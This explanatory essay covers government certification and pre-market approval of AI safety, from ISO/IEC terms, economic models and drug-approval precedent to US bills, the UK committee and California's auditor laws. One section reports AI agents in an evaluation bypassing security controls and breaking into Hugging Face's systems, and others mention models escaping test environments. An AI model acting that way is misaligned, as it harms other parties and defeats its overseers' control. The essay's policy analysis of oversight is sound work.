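# Government certification of AI safety: designs, precedents and industry support

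## What a government certification programme consists of

Certification means checking a product, organisation or person against published criteria and issuing a formal statement to those that pass. Governments have long run or backed such schemes for ordinary goods. The European Union requires the CE mark on many products before sale, and in the United States the Energy Star label marks appliances that use little energy. A government certification programme for AI safety would certify AI systems, the companies that develop them or the firms that test them. A public authority would write or adopt the criteria, decide who does the checking, and give the certificate a practical or legal effect, such as preference in public purchasing or protection in a later lawsuit.

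People hold roughly four views on such a programme. Some want a state agency to approve AI systems before release. Others would leave the checking to private assessors approved by the state. A third group would start with a small voluntary pilot and tighten it in stages, and a fourth wants no government certificate at all.

### The vocabulary

The standard terms come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write international technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as establishing whether something meets stated requirements, by testing, inspection, audit or document review. If it does, the name of the resulting statement depends on who issues it. A maker's statement about its own product is a declaration, or self-declaration, even if the maker hires a consultant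 who works under its control. Certification comes from a third party that is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user. Accreditation is a third party's finding that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. The scheme owner writes and maintains the rules, and can be a ministry, a trade association or an assessor.

Under a strict reading of these definitions, a state agency that tested and approved AI models itself might not be "certifying" them. ISO/IEC count regulators who protect consumers as representatives of users, which makes them a second party, and have no term for a statement that a second party issues. In ordinary usage, the agency's approval would still be called a certificate.

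A certificate carries no legal guarantee of its own. Any legal advantage has to come from a statute, a contract or a purchasing rule, and providing that advantage is much of what a government can add to a scheme that private bodies could otherwise run themselves.

Certification also involves surveillance, which means repeating some of the checks after a certificate is issued to decide whether it should remain valid. If the product no longer meets the criteria, the body that issued the certificate can suspend it temporarily or withdraw it.

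### Certificates, licences and registers

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman distinguished three levels of state control over an occupation. Under registration, people who do a certain kind of work must put their names on an official list, and the state turns nobody away. His example is taxi drivers, who are numbered so that a passenger can trace one after a robbery. Under certification, the state vouches for a person's skill but lets uncertified people do the same work. In most American states of his day, anyone could work as an accountant, but only those who had passed an examination could call themselves certified public accountants. Under licensing, anyone who practises without a licence faces a fine or jail.

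The same three levels apply to products. An AI register would require developers to list their systems with an agency. A certificate would identify systems that had passed a check, but uncertified systems could still be sold. Pre-market approval is equivalent to a licence, since developers could not release a system until a public authority had approved it.

Certification, the second level, can become licensing, the third, without any change to the certificate itself. Friedman noted that many states were reserving more and more tasks for certified accountants, which made the certificate a licence for those tasks. A voluntary certificate for school software would also become a licence if every public school had to buy certified products.

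### One AI tutor, from criteria to withdrawal

Suppose a company sells an AI tutor that teaches algebra to twelve-year-olds through a chat window. An education ministry owns a certification scheme for such products, and accredited private firms assess them. The example and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to designing certification and similar schemes.

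The ministry first sets the criteria. ISO/IEC advise scheme owners to state requirements as results, with limits and tolerances, in words that different assessors will apply in the same way. "Safe for children" is too vague, but a usable criterion might require the tutor to refer the pupil to an adult in at least 995 of 1,000 test conversations where a pupil mentions self-harm.

Next the company applies. It must specify which version of the tutor it wants certified, for which pupils, on which underlying model and with what input data. An early draft of guidance for AI schemes, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), would also have the scheme owner or the applicant identify which stages of the system's life and which of its properties are to be assessed. The draft lists 25 properties, from accuracy to verifiability, and its drafters expected a typical scheme to choose only a few. A certified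 system might therefore have been assessed only for privacy and security.

The assessor draws a sample of conversations, runs the tests, and reads the company's records on training data, complaints and past failures. Someone at the assessing firm then reviews whether this evidence is adequate and decides whether to certify the tutor. If certification is refused, the company can fix the fault and try again, or appeal, first to the assessor and then to the ministry. If it is granted, the assessor issues a certificate that names the version and its intended use, and the ministry adds the tutor to a public list. The company also signs a contract that makes the rules on using the scheme's mark in advertising enforceable.

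Eight months later the company replaces the underlying model with a newer one. The scheme needs a rule, written beforehand, on how much a product may change before it requires a fresh assessment. This rule matters more for an AI tutor than for a kettle because the company may update its software many times a year. In this case the scheme relies on surveillance, and in a repeat of the self-harm test the new version refers only 960 pupils in 1,000 to an adult. The assessor classes the fault as major, suspends the certificate and gives the company thirty days. When the company misses the deadline, the assessor withdraws the certificate, the company has to remove the mark, and the ministry informs schools. The tutor can stay on sale without the mark if the scheme is voluntary, but it would have to come off the market under pre-market approval.

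The ministry also has to monitor the assessors. ISO/IEC suggest that scheme owners recheck some of the assessors' work in detail, and allow the owners to keep the timing and method of these checks secret so that assessors stay careful throughout.

### The design choices

Each step of the tutor's passage rested on a choice that another scheme could make differently.

| Choice | Main options | What depends on it |
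|---|---|---|
| Object of the certificate | The underlying model, the finished product, the developer's process, or the assessor (accreditation) | A model certificate can serve many products but settles little about any one use. A process certificate can outlast updates but is no test of the product. |
| Assessor | The maker, a private firm, or a public agency | Cost and speed, against independence |
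| Payer | The maker, the state, or buyers | A maker's fee spares the taxpayer but gives the assessor a reason to please the maker. |
| Legal force | Voluntary, compulsory for some uses or buyers, or compulsory for any release | How many makers take part, and whether uncertified products stay on sale |
| Duration | A fixed term, or open-ended with surveillance | How far the certificate lags behind the product |
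| Benefit to the holder | A mark, preference in public purchasing, easier insurance, liability protection, or permission to sell | Whether a maker bothers to apply |

People writing standards for AI have had the most trouble deciding what to certify. One option is the developer's management system, meaning its internal arrangements for setting objectives, handling risks and keeping records. ISO/IEC 42001 has been the standard for these systems since 2023. The 2024 guidance reports a split over "joint certification", which would examine both the AI system and the management system behind it. Supporters thought that examining both gave the strongest grounds for trust. Some colleagues replied that long-standing product schemes already look at management systems, so a new label would only confuse the market. Others wanted no reliance on management systems at all, because a company with such a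 system sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, and may aim lower than outsiders would accept. That last objection seems right about a certificate that covers only the management system, but it has less force against joint certification, where the product must still pass its tests.

The guidance is not yet final. The August 2026 version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), was a draft open for public comment until 3 November. There is also no common way of describing the AI system under assessment. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* proposes a further standard for these descriptions because existing ones vary in structure, terms and detail, which makes it hard to compare results between assessors or countries.

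### Why buyers might need a certificate

The economic argument for certificates starts from the fact that the maker knows more about the product than the buyer does. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how badly this can damage a market. In its model, the quality *x* of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both sides. But buyers cannot observe *x*. At a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, and a car of that quality is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer. Buyers would therefore lose money on average at any price, so nobody trades.

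AI tutors can suffer a milder version of this. Say that a safe tutor is worth 100 to a school and costs 80 to make, that an unsafe one is worth 40, and that half of the tutors on sale are of each kind. A school that cannot tell them apart will offer the average, 70. Makers of safe tutors would lose 10 on each sale, so they leave. Schools then find that only unsafe tutors remain, and offer 40. Every safe tutor that goes unmade is a loss of 20, the difference between its worth and its cost. (Had at least two thirds of the tutors been safe, the average would have reached 80 and the safe makers could have stayed without any help.)

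A reliable certificate fixes this market. Schools will pay up to 100 for a tutor they know to be safe, so a maker of safe tutors can cover its costs as long as the certificate adds less than 20 to the cost of each one. Much of the cost of an assessment is probably fixed, however many copies the maker sells, which favours large companies. An assessment costing 100,000 adds 10 per tutor for a maker that sells 10,000, but 25 for a maker that sells 4,000. The smaller maker stays out of the market even though its product is safe.

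The certificate also has to be reliable enough. Suppose every maker applies, all the safe tutors pass, and a share *f* of the unsafe ones also pass. A certified tutor is then worth (100 + 40*f*)/(1 + *f*) to a school on average. If the certificate costs 10 per tutor, safe makers need a price of 90, which schools will pay only if *f* is at most 0.2. If the assessor passes more than one in five unsafe tutors, safe makers leave the market again.

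Nothing described so far requires a government. Friedman thought private bodies could generally do the certifying, and pointed to commercial testing laboratories and consumer magazines. He allowed an exception for cases where a certifier cannot easily stop customers from passing its findings on to others. Private certifiers may then do less checking than buyers would willingly pay for, and state certification is one remedy.

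The example also assumes that an unsafe tutor harms the buyer, who will therefore pay to avoid that harm. When the harm is to strangers, a better-informed buyer may still choose the cheaper and more dangerous product. Friedman gave the example of an incompetent doctor whose patient starts an epidemic, and he treated such harm to third parties as the main argument for licensing worth considering.

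### What early studies of AI certification found

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) were among the first to apply this economics to AI, in *AI Certification*. They distinguished two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can detect "credence" attributes, such as bias, only through repeated observation or at great cost. They cannot detect "Potemkin" attributes, such as how thoroughly a company tested its system before release, without inside information. A certifier can pool many observations to assess the first kind, but needs access to the company to assess the second.

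Their survey is now history, and most of what it covered existed only on paper. It sorted seven schemes and proposals into four classes:

- self-certification of AI systems, as the European Commission then proposed for low-risk uses;
- third-party certification of AI systems, including a Maltese government scheme that had opened in 2020 and had received no applications;
- third-party certification of individuals, such as those who completed Finland's public course on AI;
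- third-party certification of organisations, such as a Danish label for data security and responsible data use.

Cihon and colleagues then used their own judgement to rate each class on how feasible it was, whether certificate holders would really meet the criteria, and whether meeting the criteria would serve the scheme's purpose. They rated self-certification the most feasible but gave it a low score for whether holders would meet the criteria, because the maker judges itself. Certificates for individuals scored low on that measure and on serving the scheme's purpose. Third-party certification of systems and of organisations got the best marks overall, though the rating for whether certified systems would meet the criteria is "high" in the paper's summary table and "medium" in its text. Cihon and colleagues found no AI scheme that certified the management of a process, a gap that ISO/IEC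 42001 has since filled.

Their second and third questions correspond to two ways in which certification fails. A tutor can hold the certificate without meeting the criteria, or it can meet criteria that do little for children's safety. They recommended guarding against the first failure with repeated assessment by qualified outsiders who gather their own evidence, and with serious consequences for failing. They also cited some evidence that certificates can reflect real conduct, from studies that linked ISO 14001, a certificate for environmental management, to better environmental practices and performance. Those are correlations, and companies that were already careful may have been more willing to apply.

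By 2024 attention had moved to why so few AI certificates existed. The Certification Working Group, which brought together academics, auditors and technology companies, published its conclusions in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024). It judged that much of what certification needed was already in place, including experienced certification bodies and companies used to security and privacy audits. But it saw little sign of demand, and assessors and standards writers will not invest in a scheme unless they expect customers. There was also no agreement on what a certificate should be for. The draft standards of the time either left "responsible" AI undefined or defined it in ways that might not match what governments wanted. The group thought that only governments had the democratic backing to decide this, but that they had too few experts to do it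 well.

Its first recommendation was therefore that governments set the objectives and hire people who understand both AI and conformity assessment. The second was that governments and large companies create demand through their purchasing. Even informal notice that a requirement was a year or two away would help. Contributors to the report included staff of Ernst & Young and of Armilla, which sells AI verification and warranties, so the group was hardly neutral about increasing demand for certificates. The diagnosis does fit the Maltese scheme, which had counted on demand from government purchasers, businesses and consumers.

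The Schwartz Reisman Institute group's third recommendation was to finish the groundwork, including rules for joint certification of products and management systems and a clear statement from publishers of AI guidelines on whether assessors may certify against them. Companies were already using guidelines for certification that were not written for that purpose. The fourth was research into assessment methods, because existing methods were developed for stable products. AI systems change from version to version, give probabilistic answers, and often contain components from other suppliers that an assessor cannot inspect. The group proposed working around these problems with process reviews, impact assessments and continuing surveillance until better methods are available.

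That may not be early enough to start. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, interviewed experts from fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. It reported in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that certification was consistently among the last governance tools to mature, after standards and assessment methods. It thought voluntary AI certificates might not yet be developed enough to establish trust, but wanted discussion of the eventual model to begin at once, while the standards were being written.

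## The case for government approval before release

Supporters of government approval would require a licence, the third of Friedman's levels, for the most capable AI models, so that no company could release such a model until a public authority had agreed. They mostly have in mind frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time, and would not require approval for products such as the algebra tutor.

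The idea predates the bills now before Congress. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for frontier models in 2023, before political attention turned to investment and adoption, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models before they reached the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). By September 2026 the two men were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

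### Why check before release

For most goods, governments can wait until something goes wrong before acting. If a kettle catches fire, the maker can recall the product to prevent further harm. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running and altering a copy. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes these "open-weight" models as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released.

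The value of a review before release depends heavily on whether a faulty model can be switched off afterwards. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose a new model brings benefits of $10 million a day and a review delays it by 45 days, at a cost of $450 million. One model in a hundred has a grave fault, and the review catches half of those, so it prevents one disaster for every 200 models reviewed. The review is worth its cost only if a disaster costs more than 200 × $450 million, or $90 billion. If the fault does $1 billion of damage a day and the developer can switch the model off after ten days, the damage is $10 billion and the review is not worth its cost. If nobody can switch the model off, the damage passes $90 billion after 90 days, and the review is worth its cost.

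The calculation leaves out the losses from mistakenly blocking safe models, but it suggests that the argument from irreversible harm is much stronger for open-weight releases than for models that run only on their developer's computers. The argument also applies to these hosted models when the harm itself is permanent, because switching a model off achieves little after it has helped someone make a biological weapon.

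Supporters also argue that only a state can compel a company to disclose information and block a release. A private assessor sees only what its client agrees to show, and if it refuses a certificate, the client can launch anyway. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also relies on companies' cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that this does not guarantee that AISI sees new models before release or that anyone acts when its assessment differs from the company's. In the United States, Roll Call reported that an executive order signed by President Donald Trump in June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech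 companies will allow them to". In their letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding standards written by the government and compulsory independent audits.

Pre-market approval also shifts the burden of proof to the maker, which knows most about the product. Under most consumer law, an agency has to show that a product is dangerous before it can remove it, whereas under pre-market approval the maker has to show that it is safe enough. If the evidence is thin, the release is delayed. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, made a milder version of this point when she said that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress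 had left social media companies to regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake.

The burden of proof works only if someone defines what must be proved. Nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so a law that required this would effectively ban such models. The approval authority would need to set thresholds of acceptable risk. The British committee listed the lack of such thresholds first among the gaps in the country's rules.

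### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), said hundreds of agents had coordinated, bypassed security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure.

Politicians soon cited such escapes as a reason to legislate. In a July press release from Representative Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and that such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors". In November Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies'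 systems".

The incident strengthens the case for state control of frontier models, but it is a weaker argument for approval before *release*. The agents did their damage during a test, so a rule that applied only at public release would have made no difference. The signatories of the ARI letter recognised this and asked for examination before models are deployed "both internally and externally". The British committee likewise listed weak controls on training, containment and internal use as a separate gap.

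### What the American proposals would require

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals on frontier AI before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on private assessors. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act come closer to pre-market approval.

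Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system for frontier AI models. A developer would submit a finished model to an independent verification organisation, a private assessor, for evaluation. The government would then approve or refuse the model, and the developer could not release it without approval. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. The bill's use of private testing borrows a good deal from people who would leave the checking to approved firms. Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, according to his announcement as carried by Targeted News Service.

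Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test a model before the company used it internally or released it. The model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a stated level of human oversight of the company's research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

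Jacobs, Maloy and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Beyer's release at Targeted News Service dates the text to 2 December. It is a discussion draft, so its sponsors have yet to introduce it formally. It was then the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues judged the act the strongest of the three but called this delay its biggest problem.

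The two proposals appear to differ on what happens if the government does nothing. MONITOR requires approval before a model can be released, whereas SAFE AI allows release unless the Secretary blocks it.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had earlier proposed to give the government 45 days' access to a model before release. Opponents blocked his bill in the Senate on 29 September 2026. The effect of a fixed period of access depends on how many staff the agency has to use it and what powers they have when it ends. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar framework, in which CAISI must evaluate every frontier model before release but cannot block one, and developers may launch if CAISI misses its deadline. The institute observed that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the agency has the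 capacity to enforce it. If one team needs 45 days for each model, it can finish eight a year. The agency would then need four teams to evaluate 30 frontier releases a year, and if it had only three, six models would be released without a completed evaluation.

*A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes September negotiations among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block certain models. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. Unlike the three December proposals, this bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text by 14 September and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

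### What the British committee recommended

The Commons committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. It began its inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Five weeks later it published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps in British law and makes recommendations on each.

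The committee wanted the law to address the lack of any statutory power to examine models. It objected that developers are not required to prove a model safe before release. It also found that the government lacks the power to restrict or halt a deployment, and it treated irreversible release as a separate problem that needs stronger safeguards. Together, these recommendations come close to an approval system, but the committee thought Britain might also need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It held that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. A select committee can only make recommendations, and Britain still has no law on frontier AI safety.

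### Drug approval as a precedent

People who want governments to approve AI systems before release often cite drug approval as a precedent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for a safety review like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before AI systems are widely deployed.

The FDA's powers grew after disasters. Congress passed a law in 1938 after a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. The law required a company to file evidence of a drug's safety, but allowed it to start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept restarting the 60-day period by asking for more. By the end of 1961 doctors in Europe and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Daniel Carpenter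 tells the story in his history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010).

Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but some Americans still took it because Merrell had already supplied tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical investigation, with little supervision and few records.

The Kefauver–Harris Amendments of October 1962 dealt with both weaknesses. The FDA now had to approve a new drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a drug could go on sale if the agency didn't object. The maker had to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked, as well as evidence that it was safe. The FDA also gained authority over trials in people before a drug went on sale.

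Those trials developed into a form of staged approval. Phase 1 tests the drug on perhaps 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 on some 300 to 3,000, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA can halt the process at any point. Since 1992 it has also approved some drugs for serious diseases early, based on indirect signs of benefit such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company completes further trials. If those trials fail, the FDA can withdraw approval.

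### What delay has cost in medicine

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). About 40 new drugs a year reached the American market in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year in the years after it. Peltzman attributed the fall to the law, and found little sign that it had reduced the share of ineffective drugs. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

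Both halves of that finding are open to doubt. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). They found that drug research had become much less productive in both countries but that the decline was steeper in America, so regulation probably explains only part of it. As for ineffective drugs, the 1962 law made the FDA review medicines it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had found that 1,051 of the 3,443 products patients had been paying for were ineffective.

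Later evidence suggests that much of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more staff, in return for target dates for its decisions, and typical approval times fell from about two years to about one. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that faster access had gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that the FDA approved in that period and companies later withdrew as unsafe. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved just before their deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, a result that FDA staff disputed.

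For AI, this record supports paying for enough reviewers and avoiding fixed deadlines like the one the Institute for Security and Technology criticised. It doesn't show how much would be lost by delaying a model for 45 days, which depends on what the model would have done in that time and how soon a better one would have replaced it.

### Where the likeness to AI holds and where it fails

Patients cannot judge a pill by looking at it, just as schools could not judge the tutor, and drug companies run expensive trials largely because they cannot legally sell a drug without them. A licence for frontier models would probably lead developers to produce evidence in the same way. As in drug trials, a developer could test a model in a closed laboratory, then with a few hundred vetted users, and then release it to the public, with a check at each step. Drug law fits the Hugging Face problem better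 than a licence for release would, because the FDA's control starts before the first human volunteer takes the drug. Of the American proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to this because it includes tests before internal use.

The analogy with drug approval weakens when we consider what the regulator approves. A drug's molecule stays the same, and the FDA approves it for a named condition at a stated dose. Doctors may prescribe it for other conditions, but they are trained to make that choice and accountable for it. A general-purpose model has no defined set of uses, and its developer may change it several times a year.

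The statistics of drug trials also apply poorly to AI models. If a side effect strikes each patient independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no case among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* of about 3/*n*. If none of the 3,000 people in a trial has a particular side effect, the trial therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate above one in 1,000. The same calculation holds for 3,000 test conversations with a model only if they resemble the conversations it will have in use. People who want to misuse a model will try thousands of requests until one gets through, and drug trials have no equivalent of this deliberate search for failures. At 100 million conversations a day, even a failure rate of one in 1,000 means 100,000 failures.

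The case for requiring approval is in one respect stronger for frontier models than for drugs. When a drug does harm, it usually harms the people who take it, but a model can harm people who never agreed to use it. Friedman thought licensing was most worth considering where third parties could be harmed.

Enforcement is harder for AI models than for drugs, though. Customs officers can seize an unapproved drug and pharmacies can stop selling a withdrawn one, but neither measure works on published model weights, which anyone can copy. The Commons committee noted that most leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach, and that Chinese developers increasingly publish their weights. A British approval rule could govern what those companies sell in Britain but would do little about what people there download. An American rule would apply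 directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but would have the same trouble with Chinese weights.

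## The case for private assessors approved by the state

To approve frontier models itself, a state needs staff who can test them about as well as the developers can. Few people have those skills, AI companies pay them far more than governments do, and testing methods may be obsolete within a year. Supporters of private assessors conclude that the state should set the required level of safety, leave the testing to competing firms, and focus on policing those firms.

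### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They thought legislatures and agencies lacked the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into workable rules for AI. Companies had the knowledge but did not answer to voters, so self-regulation was no solution either. In a regulatory market, the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators whose methods seem able to achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government can suspend or withdraw a regulator's licence if the regulator's clients fall short of the required results.

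For the algebra tutor, the ministry might allow at most one serious incident per 100,000 pupils a year and let the assessors work out how to keep tutors within that limit. One assessor might hire child psychologists to talk to each tutor, while another might write software that imitates thousands of pupils overnight. If the software costs half as much and works as well, makers will switch to it and its inventor will profit. Hadfield and Clark expected such competition to attract investment in better testing. An assessor could also hold licences from several governments, which would spare makers a separate inspection in each country.

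Competition can also favour the assessor that asks the fewest questions. The ministry can guard against this by counting incidents. If one assessor's clients teach two million pupils, the limit allows 20 incidents a year, and 45 would be too many to attribute to chance. Counting incidents doesn't work for the harms from frontier models that worry people most. If a kind of catastrophe happens once in 20 years, careless assessors will have the same clean record as careful ones until it happens. The state would have to judge the assessors' methods instead, and for that it would need some of the scarce experts it was trying to do without.

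The state would probably need fewer testing teams if private firms ran the tests and it repeated one in five. In the earlier example, four government teams were needed to test 30 frontier models a year. A single team would be enough to do the repeat tests.

Spot checks keep assessors careful only if getting caught would cost them enough. Suppose an assessor can save $1 million by skimping on a model, and one model in ten has a serious fault that only careful work would catch. If one test in five is repeated, the chance of exposure is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. Skimping therefore pays unless losing the licence would cost the assessor more than $50 million. A large accounting firm has that much to lose, but a small testing laboratory may not.

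How the state rewards assessors also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models companies and private regulators that gradually adopt whichever strategy is most successful. In the model, paying regulators only when they caught unsafe behaviour worked badly. Companies adjusted their conduct to how hard regulators were looking, which left regulators with little reason to invest in better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money from any that miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. The government would still need to be able to discover what they missed.

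Fathom, an American non-profit, has done much to turn the idea into legislation. It calls the private assessors independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy regulation, whereas Fathom has sought to make participation voluntary and offer a legal advantage in return. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a draft of California's bill on IVOs, lists Fathom as the bill's source, the state legislature's term for the group that proposed it.

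### What California enacted

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI assessors on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (2026) has the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which is a form of accreditation. *AB 1405* (2026) has the same agency keep a public register of AI auditors, a wider group from which the IVOs will come.

An applicant for designation must show its qualifications and set out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency writes the criteria for judging these applications. SB 813 lists points that it must at least consider:

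- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system or model and explain the metrics and methods behind its assessment;
- whether it employs or can call on people with enough technical expertise;
- whether it manages conflicts of interest, including those that come from its finances;
- whether it is free of the client's control and does not depend on the client for its operations or management.

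The client may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account matters such as false statements in an application, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses. Under the statute, the agency will decide how much expertise is enough after consulting working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

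The law is even less definite about what an IVO should examine. It lists no risks, sets no pass mark and creates no certificate for AI systems. An early draft would have had private bodies certify models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. It listed risks for these bodies to address, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping their developers' control, and offered certificate holders some protection in lawsuits. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covers a later draft that would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety, which the enacted law does not include.

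Both laws also define a "covered AI audit", and the California Legislature narrowed this definition before passing them. An earlier text of SB 813 defined the audit as an examination of whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security under state law. The final text refers instead to the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This is close to auditing a management system and has the same weakness, because an auditor could find every procedure in order at a company whose model is dangerous. An IVO may also test the model, but the statute does not require it to.

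AB 1405 regulates the auditors' conduct. An auditor registers by paying a fee and supplying its contact details, any accreditations it holds, the state laws it audits against and a description of its procedures. The law does not provide for an examination of competence at this point, so the scheme is registration in Friedman's sense, with rules of conduct attached. Under AB 1405, auditors may not:

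- audit a company in which they have a financial or business interest that could impair their judgement;
- evaluate their own earlier work;
- assign someone who, in the past 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the matter under audit.

An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards count as meeting the independence and reporting rules.

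The auditor must give the client a report on the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any evidence it could not obtain. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish that report. The bill protects the auditing firm's employees from retaliation if they report misconduct to the state. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem. The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the scheme, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

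### Voluntary for developers, compulsory for auditors

California does not require companies to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop or sell AI. From 1 January 2029, however, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit must be registered.

A developer that pays for an assessment gets little from the state in return. SB 813 rules out any state endorsement of an AI system. If somebody sues over harm, the developer's audit to one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The assessment may also give customers and insurers more confidence in the developer.

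SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, but it gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for IVOs. AB 1405 allowed until 1 January 2029 for the register. Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which moved the deadlines up to 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria and 1 December 2027 for the register. The order does not bring forward the ban on unregistered auditors. An IVO files its first annual report no sooner than 12 months after designation, so if the agency takes until its deadline, legislators will see no such report before May 2028.

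### What the state's November roadmap would add

The executive order also directed the agency to study stronger measures by 16 November. These included stationing IVOs inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, having outsiders verify the safety documents those developers must already file, and requiring a "kill switch" that an IVO would check regularly.

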